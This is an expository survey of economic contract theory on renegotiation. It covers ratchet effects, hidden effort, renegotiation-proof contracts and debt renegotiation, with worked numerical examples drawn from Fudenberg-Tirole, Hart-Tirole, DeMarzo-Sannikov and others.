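A numerical example shows why no scheme can work. Suppose a manager's effort of e reduces the project's cost by e and costs him e²/2 personally, so that the efficient effort is 1. Without effort, the project would cost firm A 10 and firm B 10.1. If the first period reveals firm B's type, the regulator will require it to bring the cost down to 9.1 in the second period and pay its manager 0.5 for his effort, which leaves him no rent. If firm A has passed itself off as firm B, its manager can reach 9.1 with an effort of 0.9. That effort costs him 0.405, so he keeps 0.095.

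The first-period terms must compensate A for giving up this 0.095 without tempting B to take A's terms and then quit. If the second period counts as much as the first, both conditions can hold only if A's first-period cost is at least 0.95 below B's, although the firms differ by only 0.1. The regulator might manage such a gap between two types. With eleven types spaced evenly from 10 to 11, she would need first-period costs spread over 9.5, and with a hundred and one types, over 99.5. With a continuous range of types, no first-period terms can meet both conditions.

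Laffont and Tirole add that when the possible types are close together, the regulator's best policy involves a large amount of pooling, even if she would separate them all in a one-period contract. They mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

In their later paper on procurement, Laffont and Tirole let the regulator sign a long-term contract that both sides can renegotiate. This protects the firm from the ratchet effect, but some pooling can still be worthwhile. Dewatripont and Maskin report that this happens if the second period is long enough relative to the first, because the regulator then has more to gain from leaving inefficiency in the second period.

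### How sale and rental compare

In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole rank a seller's profits when she can recognise the buyer from one period to the next. She earns the most under full commitment, whether she sells the machine or rents it, and the least when she rents it with one-period contracts. Selling without committing to future prices earns her an amount between these two, and so does renting under a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate, which earns her exactly as much.

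Selling the machine and contracting for its future use are equivalent because both protect the buyer from a later price rise. In both cases, the seller's only temptation is to lower the price for buyers who have held out. The Coase conjecture concerns how far this temptation can reduce her profit when she can make unlimited offers.

The ranking also depends on whether the seller can recognise the buyer. If buyers are anonymous, a rental seller cannot raise the price for customers who accepted last period (the ratchet) or lower it for those who refused. Hart and Tirole find that she then earns the full-commitment profit even with one-period contracts.

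### When the agent's type changes

All of these models assume that the agent's type is permanent. Battaglini, in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, instead lets a buyer's type change from one period to the next, and the seller chooses how many units to supply. The best full-commitment contract may then be renegotiation-proof, which it never is if types are permanent.

Suppose that each unit is worth 20 to a low type and 30 to a high type, and that q units cost q²/2 to produce. The efficient supply for a low type is then 20 units. The buyer has a 30 per cent chance of starting as a high type and a 75 per cent chance of keeping his type from one period to the next. By Battaglini's formulas, the best contract gives a low type 15.7 units in the first period and 17.1 in the second if he is still a low type. Supplying less than 20 makes the low type's terms less attractive to a high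 type, and the shortfall shrinks over time because the buyer's initial type predicts his later types less and less well.

Suppose the seller can reconsider after the buyer has reported that he is a low type. If types were permanent, she would know that he would always be a low type, so she would offer 20 units and he would accept. Here he has a 25 per cent chance of having become a high type, so she still has a reason to hold back supply. If she could choose again, she would provide 16.7 units, less than she promised. The contract stands because the buyer will not agree to a cut that leaves him worse off, and any increase he would welcome reduces her profit.

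This works if the chance that a low type stays low is no greater than 1 − μh, where μ is the initial probability of a high type and h is the chance that a high type stays high. With μ at 30 per cent and both types equally persistent, the limit is about 77 per cent a period. At that limit a type lasts only a little over four periods on average, although Battaglini describes the condition as easy to satisfy. A customer who can renegotiate every month and whose needs change every few years has a type that persists well above the limit. The older results still apply to his contract, but only in its early periods, since Battaglini proves that it is not open to renegotiation after that.

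In *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting*, Battaglini finds that greater persistence of types never reduces the amount of pooling in the best renegotiation-proof contract. However persistent the types are, the seller does best by offering a menu that partly separates them.

### When other agents are watching

A principal who deals with many agents has something to lose by exploiting one of them. In *Turning the Ratchet*, every agent sees whether she keeps her promises about later periods. If she breaks one, the agents who have not yet revealed their types never will. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei show that this threat can restrain her, as long as she always has more to learn. A few efficient agents must reveal their types in each period, because if they all did so at once, she would have no reason to keep her promises afterwards.

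After an efficient agent reveals that his costs are low, he enters a reward phase. He produces more than the efficient quantity and the principal pays him as if his costs were high, so he earns a rent. She spreads this rent over several periods, although paying it all immediately would leave her fewer promises to keep. If she paid it all at once, an inefficient agent could pose as efficient, take the large payment and quit. The efficient agent's output and pay fall gradually until the exploitation phase, when he produces the efficient quantity and the principal pays him no more than his true cost.

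To keep her promises for one more period, the principal must pay rents to the agents in the reward phase and bear the cost of their overproduction. In return, she learns the types of some more agents. If everyone is patient enough and this information is worth more than it costs, all the efficient agents eventually reveal themselves. If it is worth less, none of them do, and the principal gives every agent the contract that suits an inefficient one.

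## The view that renegotiation costs the parties: when effort is hidden

In the last section's models, the agent had private information from the start and could not change it. A buyer, for example, valued the machine at either 30 or 10 whatever he did. When an employer cannot see how hard a worker works, the worker creates the private information himself, because once he has chosen his effort, he knows something about the likely result that she does not.

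Fudenberg and Tirole built the standard model of this case. The principal and the agent sign a contract, and the agent then chooses high or low effort. High effort makes a good result more likely. After the agent chooses, but before the result arrives, the principal can offer new terms. She sees the result but never the effort, and she pays him for the result according to whichever contract is in force. The agent dislikes risk, and the principal does not mind it.

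The model allows only one new offer, but Attar and colleagues point out that any fixed number of rounds leads to the same outcome, because all the real bargaining would take place in the last one.

### Why pay has to be risky

Suppose the agent's utility from a wage is the natural logarithm of the wage. A wage of 1 then gives him a utility of 0, and each further increase of the same size adds less utility than the one before. High effort lowers his utility by 0.4 and produces a good result with probability 0.8. Low effort doesn't lower his utility and produces a good result with probability 0.4. If he does not take the job, his utility is 0.

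If the principal could see the agent's effort, she would pay him a fixed wage of 1.49 for working hard. That wage gives him a utility of 0.4, just enough to make up for the effort. But because she cannot see his effort, a fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard, however high it is.

She must therefore pay more for a good result than for a bad one. High effort raises the chance of a good result by 0.4 and lowers the agent's utility by 0.4, so he works hard only if the pay for a good result gives him at least 1 more in utility than the pay for a bad one. The cheapest pay that meets this condition and persuades him to take the job gives him a utility of 0.6 after a good result and −0.4 after a bad one. The wages are 1.82 and 0.67. If he works hard, they cost her 1.59 on average, which is 0.10 more than the sure wage because she must compensate him for the risk.

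### Why high effort cannot be certain

Suppose the agent has signed this contract and the principal is certain that he has worked hard. His effort is over, so she offers to replace the risky wages with a sure wage of 1.49. He values the two equally, so he is just willing to accept, and she saves 0.10.

The agent can foresee this offer. If he will receive 1.49 whatever happens, he can skip the effort and get a utility of 0.4 instead of 0. He therefore does not work hard, and the principal was wrong to be certain that he had. Fudenberg and Tirole prove that, under any contract, the probability of high effort must be below 1 if the principal can make a new offer after the agent has chosen his effort.

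The agent could always choose low effort, but that would waste his ability. The principal can do better if she remains unsure how hard he worked, because she then has a reason to leave the risk in place. She will remain unsure only if he sometimes works hard and sometimes does not, in a way she cannot predict. He will randomise only if both choices leave him equally well off.

The best contract achieves this with a menu. After choosing his effort, the agent picks either a safe wage of 1 or a risky scheme that pays 1.82 or 0.67. If he has worked hard, he prefers the risky scheme, which is worth 0.4 to him and exactly offsets his effort. If he has not, a good result is less likely and the risky scheme is worth 0 to him, the same as the safe wage, so he is willing to take the safe wage. Either way, his payoff after subtracting effort is 0. In the published version of their paper, Fudenberg and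 Tirole describe the general result similarly, with safe schemes for agents who made little effort and risky ones for those who made more.

The principal can instead sign the agent up to the risky scheme alone and offer him the safe wage of 1 later. He accepts only if he has not worked hard. Each acceptance saves her 0.13, because the risky scheme would have cost her 1.13 on average. The parties then do renegotiate, but effort and pay are the same as with the menu.

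### How much effort the contract can support

If the agent is likely enough to have worked hard, the principal will want to make a new offer. She would like to reduce the risk for an agent who has worked hard, since he would accept lower average pay in return. But a less risky scheme would also attract an agent who has not worked hard, so she would have to raise the safe wage to keep him from choosing it. For every 0.01 she adds to the safe wage, she can save about 0.0046 on the risky scheme, so the change is worth making only if high effort is more than 2.17 times as likely as low effort.

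If x is the probability of high effort, the highest value that survives renegotiation satisfies

x/(1 − x) = Φ′(u0)(pH − pL) / {[Φ′(ug) − Φ′(ub)] pH(1 − pH)}.

Here pH and pL are the chances of a good result after high and low effort. The agent's utility from his wage is u0 under the safe scheme. Under the risky one, it is ug after a good result and ub after a bad one. Φ(u) is the wage that gives him utility u, and Φ′(u) is the rate at which that wage rises with u.

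Each term affects how tempting a new offer is:

- Φ′(u0) is the cost of making the safe scheme more generous. If it is high, the principal is reluctant to change anything, and the contract can support more effort.
- pH − pL is the difference that effort makes. The larger it is, the less risk she can remove for each increase in the safe wage.
- Φ′(ug) − Φ′(ub) measures what she saves by moving some of the agent's reward from good results to bad ones. If he did not mind risk, this term would be zero and there would be no limit on x.
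- pH(1 − pH) measures how uncertain the result remains after high effort. If hard work almost guaranteed success, there would be little risk to insure.

With logarithmic utility, Φ′ equals the wage. The right side is therefore (1 × 0.4) / ((1.82 − 0.67) × 0.16), or about 2.17, so x can be at most 0.68.

Suppose the agent tried to work hard 80 per cent of the time. The principal would then save about 0.015 on average by offering a new menu, with a safe wage of 1.18 and a risky scheme that pays 1.68 or 0.94. But an agent who expected the new menu could get a utility of about 0.17 by taking it easy, and only 0 by working hard. He would therefore never work hard, so he would not keep to the 80 per cent.

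The possibility that the agent has not worked hard has the same role here as partial pooling did in Dewatripont and Maskin's insurance model. Fudenberg and Tirole compare their result with an earlier one by Joseph Stiglitz, in which a monopoly insurer offers low-risk customers little cover if enough of its customers are high-risk. Stiglitz took the risks as given, while in their model the risks depend on the contract.

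### What the lost effort costs

Suppose that a good result is worth 5 to the principal and a bad one nothing.

| Arrangement | Chance of high effort | Average wage | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effort | 100% | 1.49 | 2.51 |
| Hidden effort, full commitment | 100% | 1.59 | 2.41 |
| Hidden effort, renegotiation possible | 68% | 1.41 | 1.96 |
| Safe wage only | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

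The agent's utility is 0 in every row, so he gains nothing from what the principal loses. In this example, the chance to renegotiate costs her 0.44, more than four times what she loses because effort is hidden. If she had fixed costs of 2.2, she would hire the agent under full commitment but not if she expected to renegotiate.

In the second and third rows, the wages for each level of effort are the same as those the principal would set under full commitment if she wanted that mixture of effort. Renegotiation changes how often the agent works hard, but not what the principal pays him when he does. Fudenberg and Tirole show that this is true for several common utility functions, including logarithmic utility.

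These results assume that the principal makes the new offer and that she uses a simple menu. Attar and colleagues use a more elaborate contract, under which the agent again chooses high effort with certainty.

### When the principal pays more than she has to

Under full commitment, the principal never pays the agent more than he needs to take the job. If renegotiation is possible, she may pay him more, because higher pay can make her less tempted to change the contract later.

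Whether it does depends on how the agent's attitude to risk changes as he gets richer. Suppose his utility is the square root of his wage, and he could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. The probabilities and the cost of effort are the same as before. The safe wage is again 1, the risky scheme pays 2.56 or 0.36, and the agent can work hard at most 71 per cent of the time.

With this kind of utility, the better off the agent already is, the more it costs to add to his utility. If the principal raises pay across the board, improving the safe scheme at the renegotiation stage becomes more expensive for her. Her saving from reducing the risk stays the same, because it depends only on the gap in utility between good and bad results. A new offer is therefore less attractive to her, and the agent can work hard more often.

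This is expensive, because she pays the extra whatever the agent does. If a good result is worth 50 more to her than a bad one, her best safe wage is about 1.4. The risky scheme then pays about 3.2 or 0.6, and the highest possible chance of hard work rises to 75 per cent. If the difference in value is less than about 34, she does better to pay no extra. An employer would pay this kind of rent only if that difference were very large compared with the agent's wage.

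Fudenberg and Tirole find that a rent can help if the agent's relative risk aversion is constant and below 1. Relative risk aversion measures how much he dislikes gambling with a given share of his income, and it equals one half in the square-root example. With logarithmic utility it equals 1. A rise in pay then increases the principal's cost and her saving in the same proportion, so the limit does not change and a rent would be wasted. A rent is also useless if the agent's dislike of gambling with a fixed sum does not depend on his income.

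### Why nobody has to toss a coin

Fudenberg and Tirole show that if workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the employer cannot see the difference, some will make an effort and others will not, in exactly the proportions that suit the employer. The theory therefore does not need the assumption, which may seem implausible, that a worker decides at random whether to make an effort.

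Suppose that workers' costs of effort are spread evenly between 0.39 and 0.41 instead of all being exactly 0.4. The employer sets the risky wages so that a worker with a cost of about 0.4036 is indifferent. The 68 per cent of workers with lower costs strictly prefer to work hard, and the rest strictly prefer not to. No worker randomises, but from the employer's point of view there is still a 68 per cent chance that any given worker has worked hard.

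Once workers have chosen their effort, the difference between them no longer matters, because the cost of that effort is in the past. The employer therefore makes the same decision about a new offer as before. Fudenberg and Tirole prove this only for two levels of effort, though they expect it to hold more widely.

They do extend the rest of the model to a continuous range of effort. The agent's choices then cover every level from the lowest up to a maximum. If he never chose the levels just below some higher one, the principal could offer more insurance to an agent at the higher level, because no agent below would be close enough to be tempted by it. The maximum is above the effort she would ask for under full commitment. She wants his effort to be close to the full-commitment level as often as possible, which requires letting the range extend past it.

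### Executive pay

Fudenberg and Tirole predict from their model that executives who have made important long-run decisions will be able to choose between safe and risky pay. They also predict that some of these executives, but not all, will have pay that does not depend on how the firm performs after they retire, even if that performance would reveal a lot about their decisions.

They report that many firms let executives convert a bonus they had already earned into stock options, which exchanges safe pay for risky pay. Options also let executives choose when to cash in. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had option plans, while only 14 had plans that gave executives shares they were not free to sell. Executives usually forfeited long-term rewards if they left or were fired, but some contracts let retired managers collect bonuses.

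Fudenberg and Tirole describe this match as a casual impression, and it is weak evidence. Firms might offer the same choices because executives differ in their wealth or their taste for risk. A sharper test would check whether firms do better when their executives have chosen the risky pay, since in the model those are the executives who worked hard, but the figures on pay plans can't be used to test this.

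Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that the model may also help explain why defence contractors give limited warranties. It takes years to find out how durable a piece of equipment is, and by then the two sides may have agreed to drop the warranty.

### Threats to end the relationship

Lenders and employers often rely on a different incentive, the threat of ending the relationship after bad results. This threat has the same weakness as risky pay if carrying it out would hurt both sides.

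*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates the problem with a car loan. A bank lends a customer 11 to buy a car that is worth 12 to him but only 7 to the bank. He can earn 15 by working, at a personal cost of 5, or 8 without effort. The loan requires him to repay 12 or lose the car.

If the bank always repossesses the car after a default, the customer works, repays the loan and ends up with 10. If he did not work, he would lose the car and have only 8. The bank makes a profit of 1.

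Now suppose the bank can settle for less. If the customer has not worked, he has 8 and cannot repay the loan. The bank would rather take his 8 than a car worth 7, and he would rather pay 8 than lose a car worth 12. He ends up with 12 instead of 10, so he does not work. The bank would lose 3 on the loan, so it refuses to lend. A higher repayment would not help, because the customer would still default and settle for 8.

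### Promises in a long relationship

In a longer relationship, the threat can build up gradually. In *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) consider a manager who runs a risky project for investors and is the only one who sees how much cash it brings in. If he reports a loss, the investors cannot tell whether he was unlucky or took the money. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that the best contract has the same form if he is tempted to neglect the project rather than steal from it.

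The contract tracks W, the value of everything it still promises the manager. W rises when he reports a profit and falls when he reports a loss, by enough to make stealing unprofitable. If W reaches an upper limit, the investors start paying him. If W falls to what he could get by leaving, they have nothing left to take from him, so they close the project and sell its assets.

Let F(W) be the amount that the investors can expect when the contract promises the manager W. When W is low, F can rise with W, even though the investors pay for what the manager gets. This is because the project is close to being shut down when W is low, and closing a profitable project is wasteful. A higher W makes closure less likely, which can be worth more to the investors than it costs them. The following invented figures have this pattern.

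| Promised to the manager (W) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by the investors (F) | 50 | 58 | 60 | 59 | 55 |

The assets are worth 50 if the project closes. If a run of losses has brought W, the payoff promised to the manager, down to 5, then raising it to 10 gives the manager 5 more and the investors 2 more, so both prefer the new terms. The same is true wherever F, the investors' payoff as a function of W, slopes upward. A contract can therefore be renegotiation-proof only if F never slopes upward over the range of promises it uses.

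Renegotiation thus raises the lowest value that the contract can promise the manager. That value can no longer fall to what he would get by leaving, because the investors would improve his terms first. The new minimum is the value at which F is flat.

This protects the manager after bad results and weakens his incentives. If his score could fall no further, he could report false losses without penalty. To prevent this, the contract sets a chance that the project will close when he reports a loss. Suppose the minimum score is 10, he would get nothing if the project closed, and a reported loss should reduce his score to 9. The contract closes the project with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise leaves his score at 10, which gives him the intended 9 on average.

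### What the weaker threat does to finance

The higher minimum also changes F. If the project were worth more to the investors than its assets when the manager's score was at the minimum, they would not want to close it, and F would have to slope upward there. In a renegotiation-proof contract, F never slopes upward, so the project is worth exactly its liquidation value to the investors at the minimum score, and they can never expect more than that at any higher score.

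In the invented example, the most investors can expect falls from 60 to 50. If the project costs 55 to start, investors will fund it under full commitment but not if they expect to renegotiate. DeMarzo and Sannikov state the general condition that, with a renegotiation-proof contract, investors can break even only if the project needs no more outside capital than its assets would fetch in liquidation. This severely limits businesses whose value lies mainly in future profits.

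DeMarzo and Sannikov also show how a firm could implement the contract with ordinary securities. The manager owns some of the shares, and the firm has long-term debt and a credit line. The firm draws on the credit line to cover losses, and the lenders close it down if it exceeds the limit. The amount of unused credit tracks the manager's score. When the firm is near the limit, the lenders would rather forgive some debt than let it default, and forgiving debt amounts to renegotiating the contract. The renegotiation-proof version has a smaller credit line and less long-term debt.

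Hansen (2021), in *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, points out that random closure requires the investors to commit to closing the project with the right probability, although nobody else can verify that they have done so. If they can commit only to rules that involve no randomness, they will generally be even worse off.

Quadrini (2004), however, finds in *Investment and liquidation in renegotiation-proof contracts with moral hazard* that a firm can still end in liquidation under a renegotiation-proof contract. The bank in Rasmusen's example could not stick to its threat because it always gained 1 by settling, but a threat to liquidate can be credible if the investors have nothing to gain by continuing.

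### Projects that are too good to finance

A principal may therefore prefer a less profitable project, because she will be less tempted to give the agent another chance after he fails. Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2011), in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, find this in a two-period model in which both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has no money of his own. Under the best contract, the principal uses the second period to reward success and punish failure in the first, and the agent works harder after a success than after a failure. If the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a project may go unfinanced because it is too profitable.

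A simplified example shows how this can happen. An investor can fund one attempt at a project in each of two periods, at a cost of 20 per attempt. The agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.4 if he does not, and hard work costs him 4. If a bonus for success is his only incentive, it must be at least 10 to make him work hard. With a bonus of 10, he receives 8 on average, or 4 after the cost of his effort.

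Suppose first that a success is worth 34.5 to the investor. She promises the agent a second attempt only if the first succeeds. Since that attempt is worth 4 to him, she can cut his first bonus from 10 to 6. She expects to make 2.8 on the first attempt and lose 0.4 on a second, so she will not offer one after a failure. After a success she must keep her promise, because the agent will not give up his second attempt for less than 4, and cancelling it would save her only 0.4. Her expected profit over both periods is 2.48.

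Now suppose a success is worth 36. A second attempt would earn her 0.8, so she will offer one even if the first fails. The agent knows this, so the prospect of a second attempt no longer gives him a reason to work hard on the first. She has to pay him the full bonus of 10 each time and makes 0.8 per attempt, or 1.6 in all. If the project costs 2 to set up, she will fund it when success is worth 34.5 but not when it is worth 36.

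## The view that renegotiation does no harm or helps

In the hidden-effort example, the chance of a second offer reduces the principal's profit by 0.44. That loss depends on the assumptions that she can make a new offer after the agent has chosen his effort and that she does not know what he chose. Economists who defend renegotiation accept Fudenberg and Tirole's proof but change one of these assumptions.

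Some defenders also judge renegotiation by the total gain to both parties, not only by the principal's profit. In the rental example with equally common types, renegotiation lowered the seller's profit but raised the total gain from 30 to 35. Schmitz (2005) makes a similar point about hidden effort. A principal may distort a contract to reduce the agent's rent, and the chance of renegotiation limits how far she can do this. The parties therefore more often reach the first best, the outcome they would choose if nothing were hidden. Other defenders go further and argue that the principal herself need not lose.

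### If only the agent can propose new terms

The menu in the example offers the agent a safe wage of 1 or a risky scheme that pays 1.82 after a good result and 0.67 after a bad one. If the agent has worked hard, the risky scheme costs the principal 1.59 on average, and the agent values it as much as a sure wage of 1.49.

Suppose he has worked hard and only he can propose a change. He asks for a sure wage of 1.55. Both would gain, since he would escape the risk and she would save 0.04. But she cannot see his effort, and his request gives her a reason to doubt it:

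1. Nobody works hard for a sure wage. An agent who had planned all along to ask for 1.55 would have skipped the effort.
2. Under the old menu, he does equally well whether he works hard or not. Low effort is therefore a sensible choice under both the old terms and the new ones, while high effort is sensible only under the old.
3. The principal concludes that he has not worked hard. If she refuses, she expects him to take the safe wage of 1, so she turns down any sure wage above that.
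4. A hard worker would not accept a sure wage below 1.49, so he keeps the risky scheme. An agent who has not worked hard cannot get more than 1 either.

Nobody gains by asking for insurance, so the agent is still willing to work hard every time. The principal earns 2.41, as she would under full commitment. Economists call this outcome the second best because it is the best available when effort is hidden.

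Step 2 uses the assumption about beliefs from Ma's *Renegotiation and Optimality in Agency Contracts* (1994). If exactly one level of effort is optimal for the agent under both the existing contract and his proposal, the principal believes the agent chose that level. Ma proves that under this assumption, the parties always end up with the second-best outcome.

The belief is reasonable in the example, because a sure wage of 1.55 would raise a hard worker's utility by only 0.04 but an idle one's by 0.44. But the hard worker would like the insurance too, so if the principal was already certain that he had worked hard, she might stay certain when he asked for insurance. She would then accept, and an agent who expected this would not work.

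Fudenberg and Tirole maintain that their conclusions also hold when the agent proposes, if the contract must be "strongly renegotiation-proof", meaning that the only equilibrium outcome of the later bargaining is to leave it unchanged. The second-best contract fails that test here because the principal might accept the offer of 1.55. The disagreement is therefore partly about what she should infer from an unexpected offer.

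### Selling the project to the agent

The safe wage in the menu matters even if the agent never takes it. Without it, an agent who had not worked hard would still be on the risky scheme, which would cost the principal 1.13 on average. He could offer to take a sure wage of 1.13 instead, and she would agree. That would give him a utility of 0.12, compared with 0 for working hard, so he would not work hard.

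In *Renegotiation of Sales Contracts*, Matthews (1995) rules out menus by allowing each contract only one pay scheme. He recovers the second-best outcome with a first contract that the parties are certain to replace.

In the example, where a good result is worth 5 and a bad one is worth nothing, the principal can sell the project to the agent for 2.41. He owes her that sum whatever happens, so his effort no longer affects her income. But a bad result would now ruin him, so after choosing his effort, he offers to give the project back in return for pay of 1.82 or 0.67.

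These wages would make hard work worthwhile, so the principal infers that the agent has worked hard. She expects the project to bring in 4 and to pay him 1.59, which leaves her the same 2.41, and she accepts. If he asked for a sure wage instead, she would infer that he had not worked hard. She would then expect the project to bring in only 2 on average, less than he already owes her, so she would refuse.

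This reasoning is called forward induction. The principal infers what the agent must have done earlier for his present offer to make sense. Matthews shows that a fairly weak form of it is enough to make every equilibrium second-best efficient, and that the parties renegotiate in all of them. If the agent can choose from a rich enough range of efforts, the first contract has to be a sale. A principal who expects to be weak in later bargaining should therefore sometimes insist on a simple contract at the start.

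### If the principal gets even one turn

These results depend on the principal never making an offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, tests them by allowing several rounds of bargaining, with the agent making some offers and the principal making others. If both know how many rounds there will be, a single offer by the principal in any round restores Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome. The agent in the example then works hard at most 68 per cent of the time, even if he makes every offer but one, including the first and last.

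If the principal is certain that the agent has worked hard, she will offer him a sure wage of 1.49 when her turn comes. He can expect this offer whatever he did, so she can no longer infer from his silence in earlier rounds that he worked. Later rounds cannot restore his incentive to work, because that would mean exposing him to risk again, and once his effort is over, no such change can benefit both of them.

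If the proposer is chosen at random in each round, the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the principal's chance of proposing at least once approaches 100 per cent. With a coin toss before each of ten rounds, that chance is 99.9 per cent.

Wickelgren finds that the principal does still worse if nobody knows when the result will arrive. Since any round could be the last, the agent has to choose from the menu in each one, and his choice reveals something about his effort. Suppose the result is equally likely to arrive this year or next. For an agent who has not worked hard, the safe wage and the risky scheme each have a utility of 0 this year. But if he takes the risky scheme and no result has arrived by next year, the principal may believe he worked hard and offer him a sure 1.49, which has a utility of 0.4. Pretending to have worked hard is therefore worth 0.2 to him on average.

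To discourage this, the principal has to make the first year's scheme riskier, and the hard worker bears that risk too. The highest possible chance of hard work falls below 68 per cent, and the principal has to pay more for any given chance of it. Attar and colleagues' point that extra rounds change nothing therefore holds only if the parties know which round is the last.

### If the principal can see the effort

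A client may watch a builder every day and still be unable to prove to a court how hard he worked. The builder's effort is then observable but not verifiable. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, show that renegotiation can make the parties better off in such cases, even if the principal gets only an imperfect signal of what the agent did.

Suppose the agent in the example signs a contract with only the risky scheme, and the principal then sees his effort perfectly. She makes the new offer, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If he has worked hard, she must offer a sure wage of at least 1.49 to buy back the risk. If he has not, the scheme is worth the same to him as a sure wage of 1, so she offers 1. After subtracting the cost of effort, his payoff is 0 either way, and a slightly larger gap between the risky wages would make him strictly prefer to work.

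The agent works hard every time and ends up bearing no risk, so the principal earns the first-best payoff of 2.51, which she could not have earned without renegotiation. A contract that promised 1.49 for hard work and 1 for anything less would be useless, because a court could not tell whether he had worked hard. Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that renegotiation can never help depends on the parties being able to write the later terms into the original contract, which they could not do here.

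The starting wages must suit the way the parties bargain. If the agent made the offers under the same scheme, he could exchange his risky wage for a fixed wage equal to its expected cost to the principal, which is 1.59 after high effort and 1.13 after low effort. He would then choose low effort, because it would give him a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.06 for high effort. Different starting wages avoid this problem.

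| Who keeps the gain from the new deal | Starting wages (good result / bad result) | Sure wage after high effort | Sure wage after low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1.82 / 0.67 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Equal split | 1.79 / 0.59 | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| Agent | 1.74 / 0.50 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

Hermalin and Katz first assumed that one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, then tried to extend their result to shared bargaining power. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, found a mistake in the proof of that extension, which did not properly account for how the renegotiated wage affects the agent's choice of effort. They proved nearly the same result under the slightly stronger assumption that whenever the old contract becomes more expensive for the principal, the agent's new wage rises by at least some minimum share of the increase.

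The method becomes less realistic when results are weak evidence of effort. If hard work raised the chance of a good result only from 40 to 45 per cent, and the agent made the offers, the starting contract would have to pay him 6.90 after a good result and make him pay 2.93 after a bad one. Edlin and Hermalin warn that a court might strike down such a payment as a penalty, and that the parties may bargain less smoothly with so much at stake.

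Effort also must not weaken the agent's bargaining position too much. Edlin and Hermalin describe an agent who is so tired after working hard that the principal can dictate terms to him, but if he has rested, he can dictate terms to the principal. In their numerical example, no pair of starting wages makes him work.

### Short contracts in a long relationship

The principal does not need to see the agent's effort if that effort no longer matters by the time they renegotiate. In *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990) study when a series of short contracts can do as well as a long one. According to Fudenberg and Tirole, their two conditions are known preferences over contracts and free saving and borrowing.

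Suppose a salesman's sales each year depend only on that year's effort. A good year earns him a bonus of 20, and he would like to spend half of it the following year. A two-year contract could pay him 10 each year. With one-year contracts, his employer pays him 20 at once and he saves 10. By the time they discuss the second year, they know the first year's results, and his past effort has no further effect. The new contract needs to reward only the second year's effort, so they lose nothing by waiting to write it.

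The first condition would fail if his customers took two years to decide, because his first-year effort would then affect second-year sales and only he would know how hard he had worked. It could also fail if his willingness to take risks depended on savings that his employer could not see.

### Contracts written to be changed

Some contracts contain terms that neither side expects to carry out. Huberman and Kahn (1988) argue in *Limited Contract Enforcement and Strategic Renegotiation* that parties may sign inefficient terms to protect one of them against something the other might do, then replace those terms once the danger has passed. Renegotiation doesn't require an outside surprise; in *Strategic renegotiation* (Huberman and Kahn, 1988), the parties know from the start exactly how they will change the contract, but they sign a simple one first because complicated contracts cost more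 to write and enforce.

In secured lending, for example, banks are usually worse than borrowers at running the assets they could seize, and they rarely seize them. Kahn and Huberman (1989) explain in *Default, Foreclosure, and Strategic Renegotiation* why the threat of seizure is still useful.

Suppose a bank lends an entrepreneur 25 for a project that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 80 to him. It would be worth half as much to the bank. Both can see the value, but a court cannot. The contract requires him to repay 35 or hand over the project.

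If the project is worth 80, he repays 35. If it is worth 20, he would rather hand it over than repay 35. The project is worth only 10 to the bank but 20 to him, so they renegotiate. If they split the gain of 10 equally, he keeps the project and pays 15. The bank receives 35 or 15, an average of 25, and breaks even. His payment depends on the project's value, although that value isn't written into the contract.

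Kahn and Huberman show that the rules for seizing assets affect how much the entrepreneur repays even if no assets are seized. If foreclosure cost the bank 4 in court fees, its threat to foreclose would be worth 6 instead of 10, and the renegotiated payment would fall from 15 to 13. A rule that made the entrepreneur pay any shortfall after foreclosure would do more damage. He would never threaten to default, so he would have to repay 35 even when the project was worth 20, and find the rest elsewhere at a higher cost.

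Kahn and Huberman also argue that courts should enforce the reduced payment. Under the pre-existing duty rule, a borrower who pays part of what he owes gives the lender nothing new. They suggest treating his decision not to default as the consideration.

Kostadinov (2021), in *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, applies the idea to a long employment relationship in which the principal sees the agent's effort but cannot prove it. The two sign a two-period contract with sensible pay in the first period and very uneven pay in the second. If both behave well, they replace the second period's terms before those terms apply by signing the same two-period contract again.

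The uneven terms can punish either side. If the agent has shirked, he expects no bonus to make up for a low salary, so refusing a new offer would leave him badly off. If the principal has misbehaved, they both expect her to pay such a bonus. He can then refuse a poor offer without ending up badly off, so she has to give him more. Kostadinov proves that the parties can reach the first best this way however impatient they are. They generally cannot if the principal can limit her losses by shutting down the firm.

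### Which settings fit which result

Ma's and Matthews's results hold only if the principal can respond to offers but never make them. A public agency whose staff may only approve or reject applications comes close to meeting this condition. Investors also come close when a founder who owns all of a young firm and does the work later offers them shares, but Wickelgren's objection applies if they can also make him an offer.

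Fudenberg and Tirole's model better describes a company board and a manager who has developed a new product. The board cannot tell how carefully he worked, and it can propose new pay at any meeting before the sales figures arrive. Since nobody knows exactly when they will arrive, Wickelgren's more pessimistic result may fit this case even better.

Sharecropping could fit either side of the dispute. Fudenberg and Tirole, and also Wickelgren, use it as an example of hidden effort, because a tenant does much of his work well before the harvest. But a landlord who walks past the field every day can see whether he has weeded it, even if she could never prove it in court. She is then in the position Hermalin and Katz describe, where renegotiation can help both her and the tenant.

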